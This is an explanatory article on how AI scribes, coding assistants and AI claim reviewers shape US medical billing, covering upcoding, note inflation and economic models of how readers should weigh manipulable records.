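# Clinical notes written for AI reviewers: upcoding, note inflation and how to weigh the evidence

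## How a clinical note becomes evidence for payment

A clinical note is the record that a doctor, nurse or other clinician makes of an encounter with a patient. It usually covers the patient's complaint, the examination findings, the likely diagnosis and the plan for care. Colleagues rely on it for later care. In the United States, insurers pay clinicians and hospitals according to billing codes, and when an insurer doubts a code, the note is the main evidence for it. Many of the rules come from Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

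Both sides of that exchange now use software. For the practice, an ambient scribe records the visit and drafts the note, and a coding assistant reads the chart and proposes diagnoses or billing codes. For the payer, an AI reviewer (a model that reads records or claims) helps decide whether to pay, approve or audit. A doctor's signature can be the only step between the model that drafts a note and the model that reviews it. A note that describes a sicker patient or harder work usually earns the practice more and costs the payer more, so each side has a financial interest in how its software behaves.

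### One visit, from conversation to claim

Ruth, an invented patient, is 74, lives at home and has had type 2 diabetes for years. She sees her family doctor because her feet go numb at night. The doctor asks permission to record, starts the scribe on a phone and then types very little. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, observed this routine in an English pilot and found that clinicians had to adjust how they spoke for the software to capture their reasoning. If Ruth's doctor tests the feeling in her feet but doesn't say the result aloud, the recording won't contain it.

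Different products process the recording differently. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes the process for Abridge, a scribe used in more than 150 American health systems. The study covers one large academic network and uses Abridge's own usage data, with administrative support from the company. A speech recognition system first turns the audio into a word-for-word transcript. A second system turns the transcript into a structured note, with a history, a physical examination and a section for assessment and plan. It also draws on earlier visit notes, diagnoses already in the chart and the diagnosis entered for the current visit. So a sentence in Ruth's draft may come from something she said this morning or from something another doctor typed two years ago, and the wording may not show which.

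Abridge also runs a checking model over the draft. For each unsupported claim, this model grades how far the transcript backs it and how much clinical harm could result from leaving it in. An automated system then rewrites the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag. On the company's internal benchmarks, the speech recognition had a word error rate of 12.7% but caught 97.0% of medical terms, and the checking model detected 97% of confabulations (made-up statements). These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they measure fidelity to what people said in the room. They don't measure whether Ruth remembered her symptoms correctly or whether the doctor asked the right questions.

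The doctor now reads the draft beside the transcript. The transcript is fixed, but the doctor can change anything in the draft before signing it into the electronic health record, and the signature makes the text the doctor's own statement. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians who used the AI's text left roughly 80 to 90 percent of it unchanged, and the share rose with experience. The economists interpret this as doctors learning to work with the tool, but acceptance rates would look roughly the same if doctors had stopped checking closely.

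Next, someone has to turn the prose into codes. The doctor or a professional coder may do this, and either may accept suggestions from a coding assistant. Unlike the scribe, which turns the audio of one visit into prose, the assistant works from the patient's chart, which may hold years of notes, letters and test results. It produces a list of candidate diagnoses or codes, many of which affect payment. In Ruth's case, it connects the diabetes with the numb feet and proposes diabetes with a chronic complication. It also proposes vascular disease with complications, based on an old hospital letter, although nobody mentioned that condition during the visit.

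Such prompts are older than generative AI. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that hospitals have long used pop-up reminders in their record systems to get clinicians to add diagnoses that affect payment. Documentation and coding products are also becoming harder to tell apart, since some vendors now sell them as one system and advertise the extra revenue.

The practice then sends the insurer a claim, which consists mostly of codes for the service and the diagnoses, with the identities and dates. It normally doesn't include the note. The insurer's software processes the claim first. It may pay the claim, query it or, at some insurers, automatically pay at a lower level than the practice billed. A human or AI reviewer reads the signed note and compares it with the codes only if the insurer or a government auditor asks for the record.

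By then, the best evidence of what happened may no longer exist. The network in the Abridge study keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, so a reviewer who opens Ruth's record there in the third month has a signed note but no recording to check it against. Other Abridge customers set their own retention periods.

### What a few words are worth

The simplest payment route is the office visit. Traditional Medicare pays clinicians for each visit or procedure, and the evaluation and management code, or visit level, runs from 1 to 5. For a patient the practice already knows, level 3 is code 99213 and level 4 is code 99214. According to PayerPrice's *Medicare Fee Schedule Lookup*, a commercial copy of government data, level 4 requires a medically appropriate history or examination, plus either moderate medical decision making or at least 30 minutes of the clinician's time. Level 3 requires only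 low-level decision making or 20 minutes.

Medicare calculates the payment for each code by multiplying its relative value units by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set that factor at $33.40 for most clinicians in 2026. The American Urological Association (AUA) lists the resulting national rates for office visits as $95.19 for level 3 (2.85 units) and $135.61 for level 4 (4.06 units), a difference of $40.42. For visits in a hospital facility, the physician's own rates are lower, at $57.45 and $84.50 in a table from the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2026), and the difference shrinks to about $27. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) puts the average rate cut for most physicians in 2027 at 2.31%, mostly because a temporary increase expires, though Congress may still step in.

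Forty dollars is a small amount, but a practice bills thousands of these visits, and the billing level often depends on a few words in the note. The visit is probably level 3 if Ruth's nerve symptoms are stable and the doctor changes nothing, but probably level 4 if they have worsened and the doctor starts a new drug. A pharmacy record can confirm the drug, but the note may be the only evidence that her symptoms worsened.

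Hospital payment uses a different unit, the whole stay. If Ruth is later admitted with pneumonia, traditional Medicare pays the hospital a set amount for the stay according to her diagnosis-related group (DRG). The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, explains in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) that the group depends on the principal diagnosis, any procedures, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses, which are conditions recorded besides the main reason for admission. Most of the 346 base groups split into two or three according to whether the patient has a complication or comorbidity, and whether it is major, for a total of 772 groups.

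Each of the 772 groups has a weight based on the expected cost of its patients. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the base rates were $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital, so a stay with a weight of 1.0 earned $7,277 before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors. Each extra 0.1 of weight added about $728. If one more secondary diagnosis had moved Ruth's stay into a group that weighed 0.5 more (an invented but plausible increase), the hospital would have gained about $3,640 for the same admission.

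The third route is risk adjustment, which bases payment on the patient rather than the service. In 2025, 55 percent of eligible people had chosen Medicare Advantage, under which private plans provide Medicare's benefits. For each member, CMS pays the plan a monthly base rate multiplied by the member's risk score, according to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025). The score predicts the member's relative spending from age, sex, Medicaid status and similar facts, plus diagnoses recorded earlier.

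Johnson (2026), in *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a MedPAC staff presentation, works through a case that fits Ruth. A woman of 74 living in the community without Medicaid has predicted spending of $4,170 a year. Diabetes with chronic complications adds $1,753 and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804. Dividing by the national average of $10,558 gives the score:

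(4,170 + 1,753 + 4,804) ÷ 10,558 = 1.016

Without the vascular disease, Ruth's score would be about 0.56. That diagnosis, which the coding assistant found in an old letter, nearly doubles it. These values are for the 2024 payment year, and the plan's actual payment will differ somewhat because its base rate depends on its bid and CMS reduces every plan's scores to allow for heavier coding. But a line in a chart is still worth thousands of dollars a year, compared with about forty dollars for a visit level.

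The risk-adjusted payment also goes to the plan, and doctors gain only if their contract with the plan shares it, as Dai and colleagues note. A Medicare Advantage insurer therefore has mixed motives when it reads notes. If it pays Ruth's doctor by the visit, it would like her visit coded as level 3 and her vascular disease recorded. CMS, which pays the plan, has the opposite interest in the diagnosis.

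Competition between plans strengthens the incentive to code intensively. Plans that bid below a local benchmark get part of the difference as a rebate, which they must spend on extra benefits for members. In Johnson's illustration, two plans enroll identical people, but one codes more intensively and reports an average score of 1.085 instead of 1.035. Its rebate per member rises from $88 to $120. A plan that codes modestly may then have to charge a premium for the same extras, or lose members.

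### The letter that comes before the care

Insurers require prior authorization, or approval before treatment, to pay for certain services and drugs. If Ruth's doctor wants an expensive scan, the practice sends a request with the codes, parts of the record and often a letter of medical necessity, in which the clinician argues that she meets the plan's criteria. The letter typically covers her symptoms, failed treatments and relevant test results. The insurer compares the request with its policy and approves it, asks for more information or refuses. A refusal may lead to a conversation between the treating doctor and the insurer's doctor, or to a formal appeal.

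Unlike the note, the letter is open advocacy, but its facts come from the note. A sentence that entered the chart from an AI draft can reappear in the letter as an established finding, so a reviewer with both documents may seem to have two sources when there is only one.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) collects figures on prior authorization, along with remarks from a closed workshop of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal agencies. Plans initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, providers appeal 12% of refusals, and 82% of those appeals succeed. That success rate is hard to interpret because practices presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, but it suggests that many first refusals rest on missing paperwork or on judgments that are reversed on review. Criteria also differ a great deal between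 plans. More than 5,000 procedure codes need prior authorization from at least one of four major insurers, but only 3% of those codes need it from all four.

Providers and insurers have both automated parts of prior authorization. Providers' tools draft the justification, complete the forms and write appeals, while insurers' tools sort requests by complexity and support the decision. Each round costs a plan an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30, and several workshop participants described automated exchanges that multiply the number of messages per request. Some also worried that AI-written justifications would raise approval rates and therefore spending. Federal rules now give many plans 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven days for others, which makes machine reading more attractive. Traditional Medicare, which historically did not use prior authorization to control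 use of services, is testing it with AI for a limited set of services in its WISeR program.

### How widespread the software is

PHTI describes AI scribes and automated coding tools as standard across health systems by April 2026. It cites a survey in which every large health system that answered had adopted AI for clinical documentation. There is no separate count for coding assistants. Federal data in the same report suggest that hospitals and practices without these tools are disproportionately small, rural or independent.

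Nearly all doctors in a hospital can adopt an AI scribe while a much lower share of the notes in the chart are AI-drafted. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, over half of physicians produced a first AI-drafted note within a month of getting access, and nearly all had done so within fourteen months. But physicians actively used the scribe in 71% of physician-months, and they kept the AI's note from only 29% of recorded sessions. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from the hospital's name who or what wrote a particular paragraph.

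There is less evidence on insurers' use of AI. PHTI reports that plans use AI to triage and evaluate authorization requests, help process claims and identify high-level visit codes that look inconsistent with the documentation, but it does not give the percentage of plans that do so. It seems safe to treat AI review as an established practice of unknown extent.

Dai and colleagues expect related effects wherever payment depends on coded diagnoses or activity, including in primary care commissioning in England's National Health Service, but think that less money may be at stake there and that scribes may have less room to change the amounts. Cresswell and colleagues found that many English clinicians were already pasting text from unofficial scribe tools into patients' records before the pilot began.

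### Upcoding and what people mistake for it

When a hospital's codes become more severe after it installs new software, insurers tend to suspect upcoding, while hospitals tend to point to more complete documentation. Either explanation can be right, and it helps to define the terms first.

Upcoding means billing a higher level or a more severe diagnosis than the facts support. The practice upcoded if it billed level 4 for a short visit in which Ruth's symptoms were stable and her treatment didn't change. Billing the vascular diagnosis was also upcoding if the old hospital letter was mistaken. Upcoding doesn't require intent. A tired doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion has still upcoded, though the law may treat that very differently from fraud.

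The term "upcoding" has more than one meaning. Dai and colleagues define it in Medicare Advantage as documenting additional diagnoses that raise risk scores, and they don't specify that the diagnoses must be unsupported. By that definition, even a correct entry for vascular disease in Ruth's chart would count. But they also say in the same brief that more recorded diagnoses do not necessarily mean upcoding. The narrower sense, which covers only unsupported diagnoses, is more useful for judging a single record.

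Adding a code can also be innocent, when it corrects under-documentation. Dai and colleagues say this problem is common. Busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions, understate how complex a decision was, or omit detail that coding rules require. Suppose the old hospital letter was right, and Ruth does have vascular disease with complications that her later doctors never recorded. The coding assistant finds the letter, the doctor confirms the diagnosis, and the new code is correct. Her risk score still goes up, and with it the payment to her plan, though her health hasn't changed. PHTI notes that more intensive coding would raise costs even if it is accurate, so confirming that a code is true doesn't show whether the system can afford the new total.

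Coding intensity is how severe or complex a group's patients and visits look in the codes, whether or not the codes are right, usually compared with another group. In MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), it refers to the tendency for the same people to have more recorded diagnoses in a private plan than they would in traditional Medicare. MedPAC projects that risk scores in Medicare Advantage will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2026. CMS cuts all plans' scores by 5.9 percent to compensate, which leaves them about 4 percent too high, at a cost of $22 billion. This uniform cut doesn't reflect how much coding differs between plans. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans that coded less intensively than CMS's adjustment assumed, while eight organizations coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare.

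MedPAC lists more comprehensive documentation, fraudulent data and other reasons among the causes of that $22 billion, and says the available data are often not enough to separate them. The figure is therefore not a measure of fraud. Ruth's vascular code, for example, reaches CMS in the same format and raises her plan's average by the same amount whether the old letter was right or mistaken. Finding out which it was takes evidence about Ruth, such as a scan of her arteries.

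Note inflation is growth in a note's length without matching growth in clinical information. If Ruth's half-page note becomes three pages because it restates her whole medication history and lists normal findings for organs that nobody discussed, the note is inflated even if the visit stays at level 3. Conversely, adding the single word "worsening" can support a higher level while barely lengthening the note.

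## What a record is worth when its author knows how it will be read

A diagnosis code predicts spending because of how doctors have used it. The $4,804 that vascular disease added to Ruth's predicted spending is an average over people with that code. It stays accurate only while doctors keep recording the code for the same sort of patient, and the money gives plans and practices a reason to change which patients get it. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this kind of problem for about fifty years, mostly outside medicine.

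The British economist Charles Goodhart saw this problem in monetary policy. Central banks had set targets for monetary quantities that used to predict how the economy would behave, and in the mid-1970s the predictions failed. In Goodhart's account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), the oil shock and high inflation might have weakened any such relationship, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that such regularities "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. The remark, which he meant as a throwaway joke, became known as Goodhart's law.

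Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programs, formulated a broader version in the same decade, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. He cited police forces that, under political pressure to show less crime, recorded some offenses as less serious ones. Upcoding distorts records in the same way, but in the opposite direction. The second half of Campbell's law matters for patients because a note written for the payer may serve the next doctor badly.

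Neither law gives the amount of value a recorded diagnosis loses as evidence. The loss is rarely total, and a reader deciding on a claim needs to know how much value is left.

### One diagnosis, before and after a coding assistant

Suppose a condition affects 5% of a hospital's patients. Before the hospital buys a coding assistant, its doctors record the condition in 60% of the patients who have it and in 1% of those who don't. Afterwards, the rates are 95% and 6%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for software that searches charts for missed diagnoses.

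Bayes' rule gives the chance that a recorded diagnosis is right. It divides the share of patients who have the condition and the record by the share of all patients who have the record:

Before: (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0300 ÷ 0.0395 = 76%

After: (0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 0.0475 ÷ 0.1045 = 45%

The same arithmetic is easier to follow as a count of people.

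| Per 10,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True cases recorded | 300 | 475 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 25 |
| False diagnoses recorded | 95 | 570 |
| All recorded diagnoses | 395 | 1,045 |
| Chance that a recorded diagnosis is right | 76% | 45% |
| Chance that a patient without the record has the condition | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The software assistant raises the share of true cases found by 35 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 5 points. Because 500 people have the condition and 9,500 don't, it adds 175 correct diagnoses and 475 wrong ones, so 27% of the new entries are correct.

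The hospital is right that it now misses 25 sick patients instead of 200, and the insurer is right that false diagnoses have risen sixfold and now make up most of the codes it pays for. If each recorded diagnosis brought the hospital $1,000, correct records would have earned it $500,000. It was underpaid before the assistant, when it received $395,000, and the insurer now overpays at $1,045,000, so each has had a real complaint. Whether the records improved overall depends on how they are used. For patient care, the change is worthwhile if missing a case does more than 2.7 times as much harm as recording a false one, because there are now 475 more false diagnoses and 175 fewer missed cases (475 ÷ 175).

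The insurer's claims data show only that recorded prevalence rose from about 4% to 10%. If the condition had really affected 12% of patients, all the added entries could have been correct. To find out whether they were, someone has to check a sample of patients against evidence from outside the record.

### What a reader can infer from silence

The last row of the table shows that once the assistant is in use, a missing diagnosis is stronger evidence that the patient doesn't have the condition, even though a recorded diagnosis is weaker evidence that the patient does. This is because software that searches so thoroughly for a condition seldom misses it. How much an omission proves depends on whether the author could have recorded the diagnosis and what the author would have gained by doing so.

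Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzes this using a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He can show or conceal each piece but can't misreport it, and the buyer knows his motive. Suppose there is a single test result, from 1 to 10. If the buyer treated a silent salesman's product as average, at 5.5, then every salesman with a 6 or better would show the result. Silence would then mean a result from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning repeats until only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. Milgrom proves more generally that the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, and that the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant.

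That result is attractive for a payer, since suspicion alone would bring out the truth, but it rests on two conditions that medical records often fail to meet. First, the salesman can't lie, because a demonstration or the law would expose him, but nobody can easily verify a line about Ruth's numbness getting worse at night. Second, the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. As Milgrom puts it, the model in effect lets the buyer check the statement that the salesman has reported everything he knows.

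Suppose the practice bills for a test that compares the blood pressure in Ruth's ankle and arm, a common check for narrowed leg arteries, and then submits the vascular diagnosis without the result. A reviewer has reason to suspect that the result was normal. If there is no sign that anyone did the test, a missing result is much harder to interpret. The doctor may not have tested her, may have found nothing and not bothered to type it, or may have done the test without saying the result aloud for the scribe. A reviewer who applied Milgrom's extreme skepticism in this case would punish ordinary under-documentation as concealment. Milgrom suggested modeling a salesman when the buyer can't verify how much data he has. That would be closer to a clinic, but Milgrom didn't explore it.

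A variation in the same paper fits claims review better. The buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations, so the salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A nurse with twenty minutes for a 300-page chart is in the buyer's position. An AI reviewer can read all 300 pages, so there is less advantage in choosing the best excerpts if the practice sends the whole chart. But reading more pages doesn't help the reviewer if the text is wrong.

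### Rules that allow for gaming

Milgrom's salesman can hide facts but not alter them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an author who can alter anything, though changes take money or effort. Its opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school selects pupils by that number, parents can raise it by buying books that nobody reads.

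They model this as a game between two players, the Jury and the Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The Contestant sees the rule and may change the case, which lowers the Contestant's payoff by an amount that depends on the change. Acceptance adds 1 to that payoff and rejection subtracts 1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The Contestant therefore picks the change that secures acceptance with the smallest loss, and makes it if that loss is less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the altered case to match the truth about the original. For a disputed claim, the insurer is the Jury, the practice is the Contestant, and the patient's chart is the case.

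Hardt and colleagues find a nearly optimal rule for costs that they call separable. Roughly, each version of the case has its own cost, and changing the case costs the Contestant the difference between the old version and the new one. The Jury ranks cases by that cost and raises the bar by the amount of gaming it expects. Suppose that children from homes with 50 or more books do well, and that parents will buy up to 40 books to win a place. If the school requires 50 books, every family that started with 10 or more can get in. The rule would instead require 90, which only families that started with 50 or more will reach. The school then admits the right pupils, but a family with 60 books has to buy 30 more to get a place its child already deserved.

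With other kinds of cost, the problem gets much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that small changes wouldn't improve. These are worst-case results, and an insurer's own problem may be easier, but the insurer probably shouldn't expect to calculate a perfect defense.

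Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They rated how hard each feature of a review would be to manipulate, giving 1 to gaining followers and 0.1 to adding words, because a spammer can freely write more or less. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed ratings were partly wrong. But the program simulated the spammers' responses, and no real spammers adapted to the new rule. The ranking of difficulty still applies to clinical notes, where length is also among the easiest things to change.

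The game's most doubtful assumption for medicine is that the Jury knows how much effort it takes to change a record. If an insurer had estimated in 2022 how much effort a practice would put into a letter, the estimate would have been wrong by 2024. The Jury also learns from correctly labelled examples, while an insurer's labels often come from earlier charts, which practices also wrote with payment in mind. In the game, changing a record never improves it, but the coding assistant in the Bayes example corrected 175 omissions.

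### Sick patients and skilled writers

Note inflation causes trouble for readers because practices inflate by different amounts. If every practice inflated its notes equally, a reader could subtract that amount and lose no information. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models each author as having two traits. The natural action is what the author would do if nobody rewarded it, and gaming ability is how easily the author can push the record higher. The reader wants to know the natural action but sees only the finished record.

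A hypothetical example shows how a note can mix a patient's true severity with the doctor's gaming ability. Dr. Hale has a gaming ability of 1 and a patient whose true severity is 6. Dr. Moss has a gaming ability of 5 and a patient whose true severity is 4. The severity in each note equals the true severity plus the doctor's gaming ability multiplied by the strength of the incentive. With no incentive, the notes show 6 and 4. At a strength of 0.5, both show 6.5, and the reader can't tell which patient is sicker. At a strength of 1, they show 7 and 9, so Moss's patient looks sicker than Hale's despite being healthier.

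In the leading example from Frankel and Kartik's (2020) slide summary, an author's payoff is the stakes multiplied by the reader's estimate, minus the square of the change divided by gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik find that, under fairly general conditions, raising the stakes or making the record easier to alter makes the record more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action, meaning what the author would write if nothing were at stake. Other things equal, a diagnosis that changes payment by thousands of dollars a year should therefore be less informative than a symptom that doesn't affect payment.

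Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the record to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. Clinicians read clinical notes long before insurers examined them closely. Each new use of the note for payment gives its author another reason to shape the text, which the next doctor on the ward also reads. This is a mechanism for the damage to the underlying activity that Campbell worried about.

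The model has a large gap when applied to medicine. In the model, people who write records without incentives reveal the truth exactly, but doctors without incentives leave things out. In the Bayes example, they missed 40% of true cases before the hospital had its assistant. Paying doctors something for complete records may therefore make the records more informative, up to a point, but the model doesn't show where that point lies.

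### Why a reader may choose to trust notes less than they deserve

Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what the reader should do. In this model, the reader credits each patient with a severity that rises in a straight line with the severity in the note. The slope, β, is the weight on the text: at 1, each extra point in the note earns a full extra point of credit, and at 0 the note makes no difference. Authors respond to the weight:

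written severity = true severity + m × β × gaming ability

Here m is how easy the record is to alter. The reader's loss is the average squared gap between credited and true severity. Part of this loss comes from what the reader can't learn because gaming has muddled the notes, and the rest comes from the reader failing to make the best use of the notes as they are.

A naive reader studies notes written before anyone had a reason to inflate them, finds that they match the truth, and gives them a weight of 1. Note writers then change what they write. The reader gathers new data and lowers the weight, the writers respond, and this may continue until the weight is exactly what the current notes justify. Frankel and Kartik call this weight the fixed point. Their main result is that the reader would do better to commit in advance to a lower weight.

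The table uses their worked example, in which m is 1, and severity and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The losses come from putting each weight into their formula, assuming the reader also subtracts the average inflation.

| How the reader sets the weight | Weight on the note | Weight the resulting notes would justify | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
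| Naive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until it settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

A reader who takes the record at face value does no better than one who never reads it. Re-estimating how much weight the record deserves removes most of the loss, and committing to a rule for reading it removes about a tenth of what remains.

Frankel and Kartik explain why the reader gains by committing to a lower weight. At the fixed point, the reader is making the best possible use of the notes, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm, just as a small step away from the bottom of a valley hardly changes your height. But any reduction, however small, makes authors inflate less. Very low weights are a mistake because the reader then throws away good information.

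In the Bayes example, suppose the insurer had been giving each of the hospital's recorded diagnoses 45% credence, exactly matching their accuracy, and now commits to 35%. With less to gain, the hospital tightens its software's settings, so that the software records the diagnosis in 90% of true cases and 3% of others. A recorded diagnosis is now right 61% of the time. The insurer's analysts will notice the gap and be tempted to raise the credence to match. If they do, the hospital can loosen the settings again.

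That mistake is easy to make with an AI reviewer. If an insurer retrains the model every few months on recent audited claims, the training will push the weights toward whatever the latest notes justify, and the reviewer will return to the fixed point without anyone choosing it. To keep a commitment, the insurer would have to deliberately limit how much the reviewer relies on manipulable text, even when the latest data show that it could safely rely on the text more.

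The reader also has to be large enough to change how notes are written. Frankel and Kartik describe the fixed point as the likely outcome of a competitive market, because a single small bank that underuses credit data only puts itself at a disadvantage. A small insurer is in much the same position, since a practice won't change how it writes notes for 3% of its patients. Medicare is large enough that it could have this effect. Its uniform cut to Medicare Advantage risk scores already slightly weakens the incentive to add diagnoses, because it also reduces what each one earns.

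Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylized and their point qualitative, so 0.59 is not a setting for any real reviewer. The advice can also reverse. A reader who wants authors to put in more effort, as well as to judge them accurately, has a reason to raise the weight. A payer that wants fuller records for the sake of care may be such a reader. A reader who values gaming ability in itself, for instance because practices that document skillfully also manage patients well, could have a reason too, but in the worked example that ability would have to make up more than about 38% of what the reader cares about. Outside medicine, planning around manipulation has at least some practical support. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Björkegren and colleagues, who demonstrated a method for it in a field experiment.

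### What honest authors lose

A lower weight treats every author as a possible inflator, but in the same worked example, committing to it helps a doctor who writes exactly what she finds. Suppose she has no gaming ability and the average is 1. At the fixed point, the reader subtracts inflation she never added, and so rates her average patient 0.47 below the true severity. Under the committed weight, authors inflate less and the reader subtracts less, so her shortfall is 0.35.

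If one of her patients is 2 points sicker than average, the reader credits that patient with 0.90 points above average at the fixed point but only 0.83 under the committed weight. The break-even is at about 1.3 points. So the commitment helps honest doctors with ordinary patients and hurts those whose patients are unusually ill, such as a specialist who takes the worst cases in the region. These doctors most need the reader to believe them, and unlike the inflators, they have not added severity to their notes that would offset the discount.

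Discounting the price causes a similar problem. In the example of the condition that brings $1,000 per recorded diagnosis, the insurer could correct its overpayment by paying about $478 instead, which would bring the total for the hospital with the assistant back to $500,000. A second hospital with the same patients but no assistant would still record 395 diagnoses, and would receive about $189,000 instead of the $500,000 it should have received. PHTI found that hospitals without these tools are disproportionately small, rural or independent, so those are probably the hospitals that would be underpaid. The second hospital's obvious response is to buy the assistant, so the blanket discount encourages the coding it was meant to offset.

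It helps to discount evidence by its type instead of by its author. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the response most for the data that are easiest to manipulate, so that other data count for relatively more. In their example, a credit score should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on the share of available credit in use if the history is harder to change. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ian Ball studies how to combine several such features and points out that consumers can lower that share by spreading their spending across more cards without becoming less likely to default. For Ruth, a laboratory result could keep most of its weight while a sentence about her symptoms loses some. This protects an honest doctor whose patient has a test result, but does little for one whose patient has pain that no test can confirm.

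### When a persuasive record costs almost nothing to write

Manipulation doesn't always harm the reader. In Michael Spence's well-known 1973 model of the job market, talented workers find education easier than others do, so they get more of it and employers can identify them. Frankel and Kartik note that when a signal is easier for better candidates to send, the reader can learn the full truth and gains nothing by underweighting the signal.

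Medical writing used to have a little of this property. A doctor who had tried Ruth's failed treatments could describe them in detail more easily than one who had to make them up. The time needed to write an appeal also discouraged weak ones. Suppose an appeal takes $120 of staff time to write and is worth $200 to the practice if it succeeds. The rest of the file gives a strong case an 80% chance and a weak case a 30% chance. The strong appeal is worth $160 on average and the weak one $60, so the practice writes only the strong one. An insurer that received a careful letter could infer that someone had thought the patient's case worth an hour of work.

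If AI cuts the cost of the letter to $5, both appeals are worth sending. Some patients with good cases will get an appeal that nobody had time to write before, and the content can still be true and useful. But the letters may be equally detailed and well organized, and the insurer can no longer tell from the effort put into a letter which cases the practice believes in. The school in Hardt and colleagues' example has the same problem if books become free, since no minimum number of books can then separate one family from another.

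In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, m is higher when notes are easier to alter. If m rises from 1 to 10, the weight at the fixed point falls from 0.68 to 0.20, and the best committed weight falls from 0.59 to about 0.16. The committed reader makes 71% less error than one who ignores the notes when m is 1, but only 23% less when m is 10. Nobody has measured m for clinical text, so these figures only illustrate how steeply a record's value can drop when it becomes easier to alter.

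Even with AI, a doctor who signs a false statement risks repayment, penalties and a damaged reputation. Audits can increase that risk, an option that *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds missing from this line of research. The risk depends on whether a statement is false and whether anyone is likely to find out, and hardly at all on how long or fluent it is.

Widespread adoption could eventually undo part of the damage. If every practice used the same software in the same way, practices would differ less in their ability to game the record, and readers could subtract a common amount of inflation. That is a long way off in a network where physicians keep the AI's note from only 29% of recorded sessions. Ceilings in the payment system would also limit the benefit. Frankel and Kartik show in an appendix that a reader can lose information even when all authors are equally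 good at gaming, because they bunch at the top of a limited scale. Visit levels stop at 5 and most hospital payment groups have only two or three steps, so software that moves moderately ill patients to the top step makes them look the same as the sickest ones.

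## Copying, templates and upcoding before AI scribes

Repetitive notes and coding influenced by payment both predate AI scribes. By 2018, doctors at a large Oregon medical center typed less than a third of the text in their clinic notes, and American hospitals had been changing their coding in response to changes in what each code paid for about thirty years. The fair comparison for an AI-drafted note is the note the same doctor would otherwise have signed, including any pasted text. If codes rise after a hospital installs AI, only the increase beyond the existing trend counts as the software's effect.

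### Where the words came from

Record systems made by Epic, the leading vendor in the United States, log how each character entered a note. Michael Wang and colleagues (2017) at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used such a log to examine 23,630 notes that hospital doctors and medical students wrote over eight months in 2016. Miller reports in *Copy, paste, repeat*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), that the doctors and students typed 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere and imported 36%, including laboratory results and vital signs.

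*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick et al., 2021) used the same kind of log at Oregon Health & Science University and found much less copying but far more template text in clinic notes. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig et al., 2026) found that residents (doctors in training) in the same university's intensive care unit copied 42% of their text in 2017 and 56% in 2022.

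| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Templated or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco hospital notes, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Oregon clinic notes, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Oregon intensive care notes by residents, 2022 | 9% | 56% | 33% |

Hospital doctors probably copy more because they have to write about the same patient every day, when most of yesterday's note is still true.

A second method looks for repeated text instead of using these logs of what the author did. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) applied it to all 104 million notes in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020, covering nearly two million patients. The program slid a ten-word window along each note, one word at a time, and marked the words as duplicates if the same ten had already appeared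 in sequence in that patient's record.

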